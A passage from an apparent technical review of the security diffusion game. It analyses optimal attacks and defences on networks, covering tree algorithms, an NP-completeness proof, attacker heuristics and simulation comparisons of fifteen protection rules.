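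2. Start at the far ends and work towards the root. For each node v and each number k, record the weight of the lightest connected set of k nodes that includes v and otherwise stays within v's branch.
3. To fill in these records for v, add its children one at a time. For each k, try every way of dividing the k nodes between the part of the branch already considered and the new child's branch, and keep the lightest result.

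This works because once v is in the set, the nodes the attacker takes in one child's branch don't affect the cost of taking nodes in another's.

Suppose five nodes stand in a row, the budget is 12, and the defender uses the Uniform rule. Each node gets 2.4 units of protection, so the two end nodes weigh 3.4 each and the three inner ones weigh 4.4 each. The middle node is the root. On either side of it, the nearest node weighs 4.4 and both nodes together weigh 7.8. The attacker can form a set of three that includes the middle by adding two nodes from one side, for 4.4 + 7.8 = 12.2, or one from each side, for 4.4 + 4.4 + 4.4 = 13.2. The record for three nodes is the smaller total, 12.2.

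The whole tree has n − 1 children to add. Adding each one means trying at most n values of k and, for each value, at most n ways to divide the k nodes, so the number of steps grows no faster than n³. Cygan, Mucha and colleagues (2017) report a faster method in *On problems equivalent to (min,+)-convolution*. It finds the heaviest connected set of k nodes that includes the root in a number of steps proportional to n × k. The same method finds the lightest set if we first subtract every weight from a large constant. One way to save time is to skip any division that assigns a branch more nodes than it contains.

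Waniek and colleagues' algorithm takes the starting node as given, but a single run covers every possible start. This is because any connected set has one node closest to the root, and the set already appears among the candidates for that node. The published pseudocode has two errors. It treats a root with only one neighbour as if it had no children, and it excludes attacks that take the whole branch of a node's first child.

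The problem stays easy only because every node is worth the same. Dey, Kolay and Singh (2023), in *Knapsack*, study how to find the most valuable connected set under a weight limit. In their example, a company leases mobile phone towers that serve different numbers of customers. They prove that if values can differ, the problem is NP-complete even on a star, so no fast method can solve every case if P is not equal to NP, as conjectured. Once the company has the centre, it can add any outer nodes it likes, so it faces the classic problem of packing the most valuable items into a knapsack of limited capacity.

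Giving nodes different values would therefore make the best attack in the security diffusion game much harder to find. This difficulty might not matter much in practice if the values are small whole numbers, because Dey and colleagues have a method for trees whose running time grows with n times the square of the target value. When every node is worth 1, the target is at most n, so the bound on the running time is again n³.

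The companion paper gives a method for calculating best play on networks that are close to trees (those with low "treewidth") and have no large hubs. Its running time rises very steeply as the treewidth or the size of the largest hub increases.

### Defending a tree

The Uniform defence is optimal on a clique, Equality is optimal on any network when the defender can stop the first capture, and protecting the hub is optimal on a star when the defender cannot stop the first capture. On other trees, the best defence may be none of these simple ones.

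The row of five nodes with a budget of 12 is enough to show this. The last three defences in the table protect only inner nodes.

| Defence | Protection of the five nodes | t(1) | t(2) | t(3) | t(4) | t(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 3, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Uniform | 2.4 each | 3.4 | 7.8 | 12.2 | 16.6 | 20 |
| High Betweenness | 0, 3.6, 4.8, 3.6, 0 | 1 | 6.6 | 13.4 | 19 | 20 |
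| Second and fourth nodes | 0, 6, 0, 6, 0 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| Middle node | 0, 0, 12, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

If the defender expects to discover the attack at 8.5, protecting the second and fourth nodes limits the loss to one node, while every other defence in the table loses two. Every pair of neighbours in the row includes the second or the fourth node, so the attacker cannot take two nodes without attacking one of them. If the defender expects to discover the attack at 15, the middle node should have the whole budget, because every connected set of three includes it. The defender then loses two nodes instead of three. The middle node deserves protection because the attacker cannot go round it, even though it is not a hub and has the same degree as the nodes on either side.

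No allocation can beat Equality at the k-th capture if the tree divides into connected pieces of exactly k nodes and the defender has enough budget to equalise all the weights. The lightest piece never weighs more than the average, and under Equality every piece weighs exactly the average. In a row of six nodes, for example, Equality is the best way to delay the second capture (three pairs) and the third (two triples). A star with more than two nodes does not divide in this way, because every connected set of two or more nodes includes the centre, so other defences can do better.

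According to its abstract, the security diffusion paper gives the best strategies for both players on trees, but its appendix gives only the attacker's. A method for the defender follows from the attacker's. For a given k, the defender wants to make the lightest connected set of k nodes as heavy as possible. This is a linear programme, a problem whose aim and constraints are simple sums of the unknowns, here the amounts of protection. It has one constraint for each connected set of k nodes, which may be far too many to write down. By a standard theorem in optimisation, a computer can still solve the programme in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) if it has a fast way to find a constraint that a proposed solution breaks. The attacker's algorithm does this by finding the lightest set. Solving the programme for each k gives the fewest nodes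 that the defender can lose by time T and an allocation that achieves this.

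## How hard the best attack is to find

On a tree, the attacker only has to choose which nodes to take. On a network with loops, the order matters too, because capturing one node can make several others quicker to capture. A clique of 20 nodes allows about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders of attack. In games with random spread, the attacker chooses only the starting node, so there are at most n options to compare on a network of n nodes.

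Waniek and colleagues proved that finding the best attack on an arbitrary network is NP-complete. Proposed solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but nobody has found a fast method for solving every case. Such a method would also solve thousands of other problems quickly, and most researchers believe that none exists (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

### The proof

The proof shows how to rewrite any case of an older NP-complete problem, 3-Set Cover, as an attack on a network, so a fast way to find the best attack would also solve 3-Set Cover quickly. 3-Set Cover starts with a list of elements and a list of sets, each containing three of the elements. The question is whether some b of the sets together contain every element.

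Suppose there are six elements, the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, and b is 2. The first and last sets together cover everything, and no other pair does. The proof turns this case into a network of 119 nodes:

| Kind of node | Number | Neighbours | Degree plus protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | the four set nodes | 4 |
| Set node | 4 | the start and three connecting nodes | 484 |
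| Connecting node | 12 | one set node and one element in that set | 484 |
| Element node | 6 | its connecting nodes and 16 end nodes | 20 |
| End node | 96 | one element node | 1 |

The attacker begins at the start node and must capture 110 more nodes by the deadline, or fewer if the start node counts. Either way, it needs all six element nodes. Each is the only way to reach 16 end nodes, so an attacker who misses one can capture at most 102 nodes in total. To reach an element node, the attacker must first capture the node of a set that contains the element, then the node connecting the two. In a successful attack, the attacker therefore captures the nodes of sets that together form a cover.

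With two set nodes, the attack takes 2 × 484 for the set nodes, 6 × 484 for the connecting nodes, 6 × 20 for the element nodes and 96 for the end nodes, or 4,088 in all. A third set node would add at least 484. The set nodes have to take this long so that time saved on the element and end nodes, which together take only 216, can't make up for another set node. An attacker can meet a deadline slightly above 4,088 only if two sets are enough to cover everything.

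The published deadline for this case would be 4,089, which leaves one unit of time for the start node, but the game's rules require four. Adding the missing time to the deadline fixes the proof.

The proof also uses protection levels that few defenders would choose, so it doesn't show that the best attack is hard to find when there is no protection. But in their companion paper, Waniek and colleagues prove that finding the quickest way to capture a given number of nodes is NP-complete even with no defender. That proof uses some one-way links, where capturing the first node helps to capture the second but not the reverse.

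The best attack is hard to find even when all links are two-way and no node has protection. Each unit of protection in the network above can be replaced with a link to a different node of a clique so large that capturing even one of its nodes takes longer than the deadline. Every original node then takes as long to capture as before. The problem is also hard under the High Degree rule, which only multiplies the times on an unprotected network by a constant. The companion paper leaves open whether it is also hard to find the quickest way to capture a whole network.

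### An exact method for short attacks

Waniek and colleagues give an exact method that is much faster than trying every order. The time needed for the next capture depends on which nodes the attacker already holds, but not on the order in which it took them. The method therefore has to store only the quickest way to capture each set of nodes.

Take the earlier four-node network, a triangle of A, B and C with D linked only to A, under the Uniform rule. Degree plus protection is 5 for A, 4 for B, 4 for C and 3 for D. For an attacker who starts at B, the method fills in this table from the top:

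| Nodes held | Quickest time | How the attacker gets there |
|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | starts there |
| A, B | 9 | adds A, which takes 5 |
| B, C | 8 | adds C, which takes 4 |
| A, B, C | 10.5 | adds A to B and C; adding C to A and B would give 11 |
| A, B, D | 12 | adds D to A and B |
| A, B, C, D | 13.5 | adds D to A, B and C; adding C to A, B and D would give 14 |

Once the method finds a way to hold A, B and C by time 10.5, it can discard the way that takes until 11, because any later captures would take equally long after either one. The table can begin with all four single nodes, instead of just B, to cover every possible start in one run.

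A network of n nodes has 2ⁿ possible sets of captured nodes. For each set, the method tries up to n nodes next, and counting the captured neighbours of each takes up to n steps, so the work grows as 2ⁿn². A network of 20 nodes has about a million sets, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders of attack. A network of 80 nodes has more than 10²⁴ sets, far too many for any computer, yet Waniek and colleagues used the method on networks of that size.

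They don't explain how this was possible, but it was probably because few of those sets could be captured before the deadline. The algorithm extends only sets that the attacker can capture in time, and it can store them in a hash table, which uses no memory for the rest. The deadline in those experiments was 80 and the average protection was 10. In a random graph with an average degree of 10, a typical node with one captured neighbour takes about 20 units of time to capture, so an attack captures only a handful of nodes. There are about 24 million ways to choose five nodes from 80, and many of those sets are not connected.

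The companion paper's bound supports this explanation. The computing time needed to find the quickest capture of z nodes grows no faster than nᶻ⁺¹ times the number of links, which is polynomial if z is fixed. Strong protection keeps the attack short, so it can make the best attack easier to calculate.

A more serious problem is that the published pseudocode counts no time for taking the first node. This omission may come from the companion paper, where the first node is active from the beginning. It can change which attack is best. In the four-node network, taking the nodes in the order B, C, A is quicker than A, B, C, but leaving out the first node's time makes A, B, C quicker, at 6 against 6.5.

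A free first capture encourages the attacker to start at a hub. It also removes the Equality rule's main benefit, delaying the first capture as long as possible. If the experiments ran the code as printed, they probably made Equality look worse against the optimal attack than it is.

### Simple rules for the attacker

For larger networks, Waniek and colleagues give the attacker five rules for choosing the next node among those it can reach:

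- **Greedy** takes the node with the shortest activation time.
- **Majority** takes the node with the most captured neighbours, however long that takes.
- **Mixed** uses Greedy with a fixed probability at each step, and Majority otherwise.
- **Epsilon-First** uses Majority until a chosen fraction of the time limit has passed, and Greedy from then on.
- **Epsilon-Decreasing** uses Greedy with probability t/T at time t, so it starts with Majority and gradually changes to Greedy.

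Greedy maximizes the attacker's immediate gain. Majority tends to reach hubs sooner, which takes more resources at first but gives the attacker access to more of the network. The last two rules assume that an attacker should use more resources early to capture more nodes later. Every possible starting node was tried, and the one that led to the most captures was kept.

In their simulations, an attacker who mostly used Greedy usually came close to the optimum. But neither Greedy nor Majority can guarantee this. The companion paper describes an unprotected network on which both do badly. The starting node is linked to k² ordinary nodes, and each of these is also linked to all k − 1 hubs. An ordinary node takes k to capture at first, and less as the attacker captures hubs. A hub takes k² divided by the number of ordinary nodes already captured.

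A good plan is to capture k ordinary nodes, then all the hubs, then everything else. The first two stages take k per node and the last takes 1 per node, for a total of 3k² − 2k. An attacker using Greedy takes the hubs too late. It captures at least k ordinary nodes before the first hub, at least 2k before the second, and so on, so the ordinary nodes alone take at least

k² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

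An attacker using Majority captures the hubs too early, when it holds few of their neighbours, and capturing the hubs alone takes at least k² × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k). These sums grow like the logarithm of k, so both rules can be worse than the optimum by a factor that grows with log n.

But the factor grows slowly. With k = 100, the network has 10,100 nodes, and the good plan takes 29,800 while Greedy takes at least 51,800, or 1.7 times as long. With about a million nodes, the lower bound for Greedy is only 2.5 times what the good plan takes.

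These figures are for the time needed to capture the whole network. If the attacker has a deadline and wants as many nodes as possible, Greedy can do much worse. Suppose the attacker holds a node with two neighbours. One is an unprotected hub with 30 outer nodes, which takes 31 to capture. The other is the first of two protected nodes in a row, which take 30 each. With 61 units of time left, Greedy takes the two nodes in the row and runs out of time. The best attack takes the hub and then its 30 outer nodes at one unit each, for a total of 31 nodes. (An attacker free to try every start could avoid this mistake by starting at an outer node.)

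A cleverer rule might do better than Greedy on many networks. But the companion paper states that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can always capture a given number of nodes within (1 − ε) ln n times the shortest possible time, for any ε above zero. The proof relies on a similar limit for set cover, where n is the number of elements. The network it builds has more nodes than the set cover problem has elements, so the exact factor is less certain than its logarithmic growth.

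As mentioned earlier, networks with low treewidth and no large hubs are an exception. A tree has treewidth 1 and a ring has treewidth 2. If the treewidth is θ and the highest degree is δ, the companion paper's method finds the quickest capture of z nodes in a number of steps proportional to

θδ × ((θδ)!)² × z² × n

For fixed θ and δ, this running time is polynomial. But the squared factorial is about 520,000 when the treewidth is 2 and the highest degree is 3, and about 1.7 × 10²⁴ when they are 3 and 5. The method is therefore of little practical use on most social networks.

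### When to attack a hub

Greedy and Majority differ mainly in when they take hubs. *Optimal diversification strategies in the networks of related products* works out the best time to take the hub of a wheel, a ring of nodes with a hub linked to all of them.

Suppose the ring has 100 nodes, there is no protection, and the attacker already holds one ring node. Every ring node has three neighbours, so the next one along takes 3 units before the hub falls and 1.5 afterwards. The hub takes 100/L if the attacker holds L ring nodes. The very last ring node takes only 1, because the attacker by then holds all its neighbours. The time needed to capture the rest of the wheel is therefore

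3(L − 1) + 100/L + 1.5(99 − L) + 1

| Ring nodes held when attacking the hub | Total time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 248 |
| 4 | 177.5 |
| 8 | 171 |
| 12 | 172.8 |
| 34 | 200.4 |

The best time to attack the hub is when the attacker holds eight ring nodes. A greedy attacker waits until it holds 34, because until then the next ring node takes less time than the hub. Attacking four nodes too early is 6.5 units worse than attacking at the best time, while attacking four nodes too late is only 1.8 units worse, so an attacker who is unsure should wait a little.

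The best L is close to the square root of 100/1.5, which is about 8.2. The paper's printed formula has a plus sign where there should be a minus, and would give about five. The paper also reports that the best time is when about 7% of the nodes are active, but this share depends on the size of the wheel and is less than 1% with 10,000 ring nodes.

Good timing also helps moderately on less regular networks. The paper's simulations used networks of 1,000 nodes, ten of them hubs. In the networks with the largest hubs, the best-timed attack took 80% as long as Greedy or Majority.

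The wheel also shows why protecting a hub can be a poor use of the budget. If the defender puts 300 units on the hub, the attacker should first capture 16 ring nodes, and the total rises from 171 to only 195.5. If the defender instead gives 3 units to each ring node, the total rises to about 328.

On the unprotected wheel, an attacker with less than 43 units of time should leave the hub alone, because going round the ring captures at least as many nodes. A defender who expects to discover the attack within that time therefore gains nothing by protecting the hub.

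### What the difficulty means for a defender

NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so it offers a defender little protection. An attacker has to solve the problem for only one network, which may not be a hard case, and an attack can do serious damage without being the best possible.

The defender's problem may be even harder, because the defender has to predict the best attack on every allocation it considers, while the attacker has to find the best attack on only one.

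Designing the defence against an attacker who follows a simple rule is a shortcut that can fail badly. In the earlier example with a hub and two nodes in a row, the defender has put 57 units of protection on the row. This limits Greedy to two nodes, but the best attack takes 31. If the defender moves all 57 units to the hub, the hub takes 88 units of time to capture, and no attack from the same start can take more than two nodes in 61 units of time. A defender who tested only against Greedy would see no difference between the two defences.

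In *Security Games with Layered Defenses*, Ling, Černý and colleagues (2026) find the same danger in a different kind of game, based on computer security. An intruder can take several routes to a single target, each with a series of controls, such as a firewall followed by a password check. The defender decides how long an attempt on each control takes, subject to a fixed total. Attempts can fail, and the intruder can switch routes at any point.

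Ling and colleagues proved that intruders who never switch routes, and greedy intruders, who always choose the control with the best immediate prospects, can do arbitrarily worse than the best intruder. They also proved that the best defence against a greedy intruder can be arbitrarily bad against a better one.

In this game the defender does not need to take that risk, because the best attack is easy to calculate. The intruder can calculate a Gittins index for each route, which measures how good an alternative would have to be to justify abandoning that route. The best attack always continues on the route with the highest index. Each index depends only on its own route, so the intruder can find the best attack without considering every combination of progress on all the routes.

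*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) extends this method to networks whose routes can divide and rejoin. On every large network tested, its algorithm found the indices in under 15 seconds, while a standard method failed to finish in 15 minutes. The paper also gives an example of what an intruder can lose by oversimplifying. One control is slow to attack but certain to be breached. Another is quicker and opens up 20 further controls, each with a 10% chance of success. An intruder who treats these as 20 separate routes, each with its own first control, chooses the slow option and scores 0.082 on a scale that rewards early success, while the best attack scores 0.177.

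The problem becomes NP-hard again if some steps require the intruder to complete all the branches instead of any one of them. This version is closer to the security diffusion game, where captures on different sides of a node combine to weaken it.

Defenders can also lose a lot by using a simple rule. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) compared optimised defences with a rule that protects nodes on the shortest route to a target. One test used Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable demonstration system that resembles a social media site. Its attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take, has 33 nodes. With five nodes protected, the intruder's chance of success was 0.275 under the shortest-route rule and 0.09 under the optimised defence. The rule did badly because the intruder could switch to a parallel route.

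The gap depends on the network and the budget. The attack graph of an industrial robot had one clear bottleneck, and both methods selected that node when the defender could protect only one. With five protected nodes, the intruder's chance of success was 0.167 under the rule and 0.025 under the optimised defence.

*The Illusion of Optimal Defense* (Shin, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed defences against an attacker that learned by trial and error. The attacker found ways round the defences and did better than attackers that moved at random. This is weaker evidence, since random movement is easy to beat.

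These results are a reason not to assume a predictable attacker, but the figures do not apply to the security diffusion game. In the games of Ling, Tan, Kouam and their co-authors, the intruder needs to reach only one target, and each attempt or advance involves chance. The security diffusion game has no chance, and every captured node counts equally. An undefended route to an important node could be disastrous in an attack graph, but in the diffusion game the defender loses only the nodes that the attacker has time to capture.

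## Fifteen defence rules tested on random and real networks

Nobody can calculate the best defence of a large, irregular network, so Waniek and colleagues compared their fifteen rules by simulation. Giving every node an equal share of protection worked fairly well on most networks, and usually beat making every node equally difficult to capture. Some rules that use the network's shape did better, but the best one depended on the type and size of the network.

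### The set-up

Waniek and colleagues generated networks of 80 and 1,000 nodes from the five models described earlier: random graphs, small-world networks, preferential attachment, scale-free networks and random trees. The budget was always Φ = 10n, an average of ten units of protection per node, and the time limit was T = n. They averaged 100 runs for each pair of defence and attack, with a new network for each run.

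They also tested the rules on four real social networks: a university karate club and three fragments of Facebook. The Facebook fragments come from a collection in which each network consists of one user's friends and the links among them, so they are unusually close-knit.

The tests used the optimal attack on networks of up to 80 nodes and the best of a set of simple attacks on larger ones.

The budget grows with the number of nodes but not with the number of links, so it provides much more protection on a sparse network. The High Degree rule is a convenient way to measure this because it slows every capture by the same factor.

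| Network | Nodes | Average degree | Slowdown under High Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 80 or 1,000 | 2 | 6 times |
| Scale-free | 80 or 1,000 | about 2.8 | 4.6 times |
| Preferential attachment | 80 or 1,000 | about 6 | 2.7 times |
| Random graph, small-world | 80 or 1,000 | 10 | 2 times |
| Karate club | 34 | 4.6 | 3.2 times |
| Facebook, small | 61 | 8.9 | 2.1 times |
| Facebook, medium | 333 | 15.2 | 1.7 times |
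| Facebook, large | 786 | 35.7 | 1.3 times |

The paper shows the share of nodes captured in each pairing only as a shade of colour, but simple cases indicate the scale. On an 80-node tree under the Uniform rule, capturing seven nodes takes at least 83 units of time: 70 for their protection, 12 for the links among them and 1 for a link to the rest of the tree. The attacker has 80 units, so it can capture at most six nodes. In the ring from which each small-world network was made, every node has links to the five nearest on either side, and an attacker who goes round the ring captures nine of the 80 nodes before time runs out. When attacks capture so few nodes, a rule that saves one more node than another does much better.

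### Why Uniform usually beat Equality

At 80 nodes, Uniform was one of the more effective rules, and Equality usually did considerably worse. Waniek and colleagues attribute this to the hubs. Under Uniform, hubs remain harder to capture than other nodes, which discourages the attacker from targeting them. Under Equality, hubs are no harder to capture than other nodes.

The table shows the effect on a preferential-attachment network of 80 nodes. It gives the time needed to capture a node with 3 links and a hub with 20, assuming a typical Equality water level of 15.5.

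| Rule | Node with 3 links | Hub with 20 links | Same hub with 4 neighbours captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 15.5 | 20 | 5 |
| Uniform | 13 | 30 | 7.5 |
| High Degree | 8.1 | 54.2 | 13.5 |

Equality's longer delay before the first capture helps little here, because it only raises the time from 13 to 15.5 and the attacker has 80 units. The experiment used a single ratio of budget to time, chosen because it showed the trends clearly. With quicker detection or a larger budget, Equality might have ranked much higher.

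The results on real networks support this. Waniek and colleagues report that Equality worked well where the attacker could take only a few nodes. The karate club, which is small enough to check by hand, has a time limit of 34. Under Equality, the two most popular members (with 17 and 16 friends) get no protection, and degree plus protection is about 14.5 for everyone else. The first two captures take at least 28.9 and a third takes at least 7.2 more, so the attacker gets two members. Under Uniform the attacker gets three, because the club includes three mutual friends, with 2, 4 and 4 friends in all, whom the attacker can capture in 12 + 14 + 7 = 33.

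Equality's weakness probably also depends on the network having hubs. In the small-world networks, most nodes have close to ten links, and the Low Degree rule gives a node with d links roughly 100/d units of protection. Degree plus protection is then about 20.5 for a node with 8 links, 20 for one with 10 and 20.3 for one with 12. Low Degree therefore allocates protection almost as Equality does, and it was one of the two best rules on small-world networks of 80 nodes.

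### The best rule for each type of network

The table lists the defence rules that lost the fewest nodes. The attack is the optimal one on networks of 80 nodes and the best of the simple attacks on networks of 1,000.

| Network | Best at 80 nodes | Best at 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | Low Closeness, Low Betweenness | High Shapley closeness, High Closeness, High Shapley degree, High Degree |
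| Scale-free | High Shapley degree, High Shapley closeness | Low Shapley degree, then Low Betweenness |
| Preferential attachment | High Shapley degree, Low Shapley closeness | High Degree |
| Small-world | Low Closeness, Low Degree | Low Shapley closeness |
| Random tree | High Shapley degree | High Degree |

At 80 nodes, the High and Low versions of the rules based on Shapley degree and Shapley closeness were usually among the best. Waniek and colleagues found these four rules consistently more effective than those based on ordinary centrality, and concluded that a defence should consider what nodes do jointly.

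Shapley closeness does well partly because it is nearly the same as the Uniform rule on some of these networks. Both versions become the Uniform rule when no two nodes are more than three steps apart, and the random graphs, small-world networks and preferential-attachment networks come close to this at 80 nodes. In a random graph of that size, about three quarters of the nodes are within two steps of a typical node. The good results for Shapley closeness on these networks are therefore mostly further evidence that spreading the defence evenly works well.

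Rules based on ordinary closeness also distribute protection fairly evenly, much as Uniform does. In an 80-node random graph, a node with 16 links is on average about 1.9 steps from the others, and a node with 5 links about 2.4. High Closeness therefore gives the first node about a quarter more protection than the second, whereas High Degree gives it more than three times as much. The small difference under closeness would explain why High and Low Closeness usually performed similarly although they favour opposite nodes.

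The High Shapley degree rule has a better claim to use the network's shape well. It was the best or joint best rule on three of the five types at 80 nodes. The Shapley degree scores of all nodes add up to n, so with a budget of 10n each node gets ten times its score. The same allocation results from giving every node 10 units and then moving some protection along each link, from the end with fewer links to the end with more. If the two ends have degrees a and b, with b the larger, the amount moved is

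10/(1 + a) − 10/(1 + b)

A link between a node of degree 1 and a hub of degree 5 moves 3.3 units to the hub, while a link between nodes of degree 8 and 12 moves only 0.3. The rule therefore favours nodes that have more links than their neighbours, and a hub surrounded by equally large hubs gets no more than an average node. Michalak and colleagues describe this as power that comes from being connected to the powerless. The rule is also quick to compute, because their formula needs only the degrees of a node and its neighbours, and the work for a whole network grows in proportion to its nodes and links.

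The success of the High Shapley degree rule still does not show that joint effects are the reason. Shapley betweenness also accounts for joint effects, yet its High version was the worst of the Shapley rules in every case and its Low version was on average worse than the other four. A fairer test would compare the Shapley rules with simple blends, such as half the budget shared equally and half in proportion to degree, but the experiment included none.

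Some of the differences at 80 nodes must also be very small. On almost any random tree of that size, an attacker facing Uniform can find six nodes to capture in time, but never more than six. Equality gives the same result, since capturing seven nodes would take about 83.8. High Shapley degree ranked first on these trees, but capturing a six-node branch joined to the rest by one link takes at most about 74 under that rule, so the attacker can usually capture six nodes under this rule too. Any lead on these trees must come from unusual cases or from details of the program that the paper does not describe.

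### The surprise of Low Betweenness

Surprisingly, Low Betweenness always beat High Betweenness at 80 nodes, and in many cases it was one of the best rules. Nodes of low betweenness include the outermost nodes, which lead nowhere, but as Waniek and colleagues point out, they also include members of cliques and other dense groups. These groups are attractive targets in this game because each capture makes the remaining members quicker to capture.

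High Betweenness gives these groups little protection because it uses the budget on nodes that connect different parts of the network. That helps if the attacker has to pass through those nodes, but in a well-connected network the attacker can usually take another route or stay inside one dense group until time runs out.

The results for Low Betweenness on trees need particular caution because they depend on how the formula was adjusted for nodes with a betweenness of zero. More than a third of the nodes in a large random tree are end nodes with that score. Replacing zero with a very small number would give nearly the whole budget to the end nodes, while a larger number would spread it much more evenly.

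### What changed at 1,000 nodes

High Degree was fairly effective on the small networks. On networks of 1,000 nodes, it beat most other rules in many cases, and its advantage was greatest on preferential-attachment networks.

The reason is that larger networks of this kind have larger hubs. The largest hub typically has about 27 links in a network of 80 nodes and about 95 in a network of 1,000. Uniform gives the hub 10 units in both cases, which increases the time needed to capture it by 37% in the smaller network but only 11% in the larger one. High Degree more than doubles the time in both. The larger hub is also a more valuable target, because capturing it puts about 95 nodes within reach and the attacker has far more time to exploit them.

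High Betweenness produced both the best and the worst results of any defence at this size. It worked very well against attackers who mostly used Majority and much worse against those who mostly used Greedy. Waniek and colleagues suggest that betweenness is more unevenly distributed in large networks, so the rule concentrates protection on a few nodes. A Majority attacker ignores activation times and attacks those nodes anyway, while a Greedy attacker avoids them. The defender cannot choose the attacker's method, so the bad results matter more than the good ones.

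On other networks, the advantage of any one rule is less clear. The four best rules on large random graphs differed by less than one captured node. On scale-free networks, High Shapley degree was one of the two best rules with 80 nodes, but its opposite, Low Shapley degree, was the best with 1,000. If either rule had identified the nodes that most needed protection, its opposite should have done badly.

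An earlier version of the study, *Security Diffusion Games* (Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi, 2018), suggests that Uniform remains competitive at this size, though it covered fewer rules and none based on the Shapley value. On random graphs of 1,000 nodes, Uniform was one of four leading rules whose results differed by less than one node. On scale-free networks, it came a close second to Low Betweenness. The authors singled out High Degree as the best choice only on preferential-attachment networks.

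The first version of the paper recommends a centrality rule for networks whose nodes differ a lot and an equal share for each node when they are more alike, but the second concludes that a Shapley-based rule works best for the defender. The earlier advice seems safer for a defender who isn't sure of the network's exact shape, because no single Shapley rule is best throughout the later results.

In the 2018 version, High Closeness did better than Low Closeness in 61.8% of simulations on random graphs, 80.1% on scale-free networks and 86.9% on preferential-attachment networks. But these figures combine results from different methods of attack. The later paper found that Low Closeness was one of the two best rules against the optimal attack on random graphs of 80 nodes. A rule that does better on average across attacks can therefore be the wrong choice for a defender who has to plan for the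 optimal attack.

### Which networks were easiest to attack

The type of network affected how many nodes were lost more than the choice among the fifteen rules did. Small-world networks lost the most nodes on average, and trees the fewest. At 80 nodes, preferential-attachment and scale-free networks lost more than random graphs. At 1,000 nodes, the least damaging result on a small-world network was worse than the most damaging result on any other type.

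Waniek and colleagues attribute the weakness of small-world networks to their short distances, which let an attacker quickly reach less protected parts. This is probably not the main reason, because the random graphs, which have the same average degree and slightly shorter distances, should then have been even easier to attack.

Clustering is a better explanation. In the small-world networks, roughly three in ten pairs of a node's neighbours have a link to each other. In the random graphs this falls from about one pair in eight at 80 nodes to one in a hundred at 1,000, which would also explain why the gap widens. Clustering helps the attacker because nodes captured early then share many neighbours. On the original ring under Uniform, where degree plus protection is 20 for every node, the captures take 20, 20, 10, 6.7, 5 and 4 units of time, and every later node also takes 4. In a part of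 a random graph without such clusters, a typical node takes 20 until the attacker holds a second neighbour. (Moving a quarter of the links breaks up some of the ring's clusters, so the actual small-world networks are somewhat less favourable to the attacker than the ring.)

Trees are at the opposite extreme, because earlier captures don't help the attacker make later ones. The authors think this is because there is only one path between any two nodes, which leaves the attacker little choice. The budget also adds more to a tree than to the other networks, as the first table showed.

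The authors say preferential-attachment and scale-free networks were easier to attack because of their hubs. That makes sense for preferential attachment, but no node in this experiment's scale-free networks had more than ten links, the average in the random graphs. The scale-free networks were probably easier to attack because most of their nodes have two or three links. Under Uniform, such a node with one captured neighbour takes 12 or 13 units of time to capture, compared with 20 for a typical node in a random graph.

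The effect of network size is harder to assess. Among the real networks, larger ones generally lost a larger share of their nodes, and the authors conclude that smaller networks are easier to defend. But the time limit also rose, from 34 for the karate club to 786 for the largest Facebook fragment, while the average protection stayed at ten units. Captures are slow at first and then speed up, so a longer attack gains more from the faster phase. On the ring, the same attack takes 9 of 80 nodes (11%) within 80 units of time, and 239 of 1,000 (24%) within 1,000 units.

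The larger real networks were also much denser. The largest Facebook fragment has nearly eight times the average degree of the karate club, so the same protection per node slows an attack on it far less. A test of size alone would have to hold the density and the time limit constant.

The rules ranked in a broadly similar order on the real and generated networks. Random, Low Degree, High Betweenness and High Shapley betweenness were among the worst on the real ones. The real-network results are less reliable because each comes from a single network instead of an average over 100. Sometimes a small change in the attacker's method caused a sudden jump in the damage, as with a mix of 20% Greedy and 80% Majority against Low Shapley degree on the largest Facebook fragment.

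### How close the attacks came to the optimum

On networks of 80 nodes, an attacker who mostly used Greedy usually came close to the optimal attack. Adding a small share of Majority to Greedy, or of Greedy to Majority, tended to give worse results than using the main method alone. Epsilon-First generally beat the simple mixtures, while Epsilon-Decreasing was usually worse than either pure method.

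The ranking of the defences hardly depended on whether the attacker was optimal. When Waniek and colleagues replaced the optimal attack with the best simple one, only Uniform and Low Shapley closeness changed places, with Uniform moving slightly ahead. These two rules are nearly identical on several of the networks, so the swap matters little. This is good evidence that the best simple attack can adequately replace the optimal one for ranking defences at 80 nodes.

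It is weaker evidence for networks of 1,000 nodes. Attacks on the small networks end after a handful of captures, so an attacker who captures a hub early has little time to benefit from it. On the large networks, the best simple attack was usually a version of Epsilon-First, and Epsilon-Decreasing often beat both pure methods. Planning ahead evidently mattered more there, and an optimal attacker might gain more from it than any of the simple methods did. Greedy's good results at 80 nodes may not carry over, since Waniek and colleagues proved in the companion paper that it does badly on some networks.

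This check was possible for trees, because the paper's own tree algorithm needs something like a billion steps for 1,000 nodes, which an ordinary computer can manage. It would have been useful because High Degree came first on large trees. Against an optimal attacker, neither Uniform nor High Degree can lose more than 83 of the 1,000 nodes, and both should usually lose around 80. If High Degree led by more than a few nodes in the simulations, that was because the simple attacks were not optimal.

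### How close the defences came to the optimum

The main experiment compares the fifteen rules only with each other. A rule could rank first and still lose many more nodes than necessary.

Waniek and colleagues computed the best possible defence for networks of six nodes with an average degree of 2, averaging the results over 100 runs. They used a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables are amounts of protection and others are yes-or-no variables for whether a given attack captures a given node in time. The programme needs a set of constraints for every possible attack, so it was practical only for very small networks. They report that the computed defence did considerably better than most of the rules, but only slightly better than the centrality rules.

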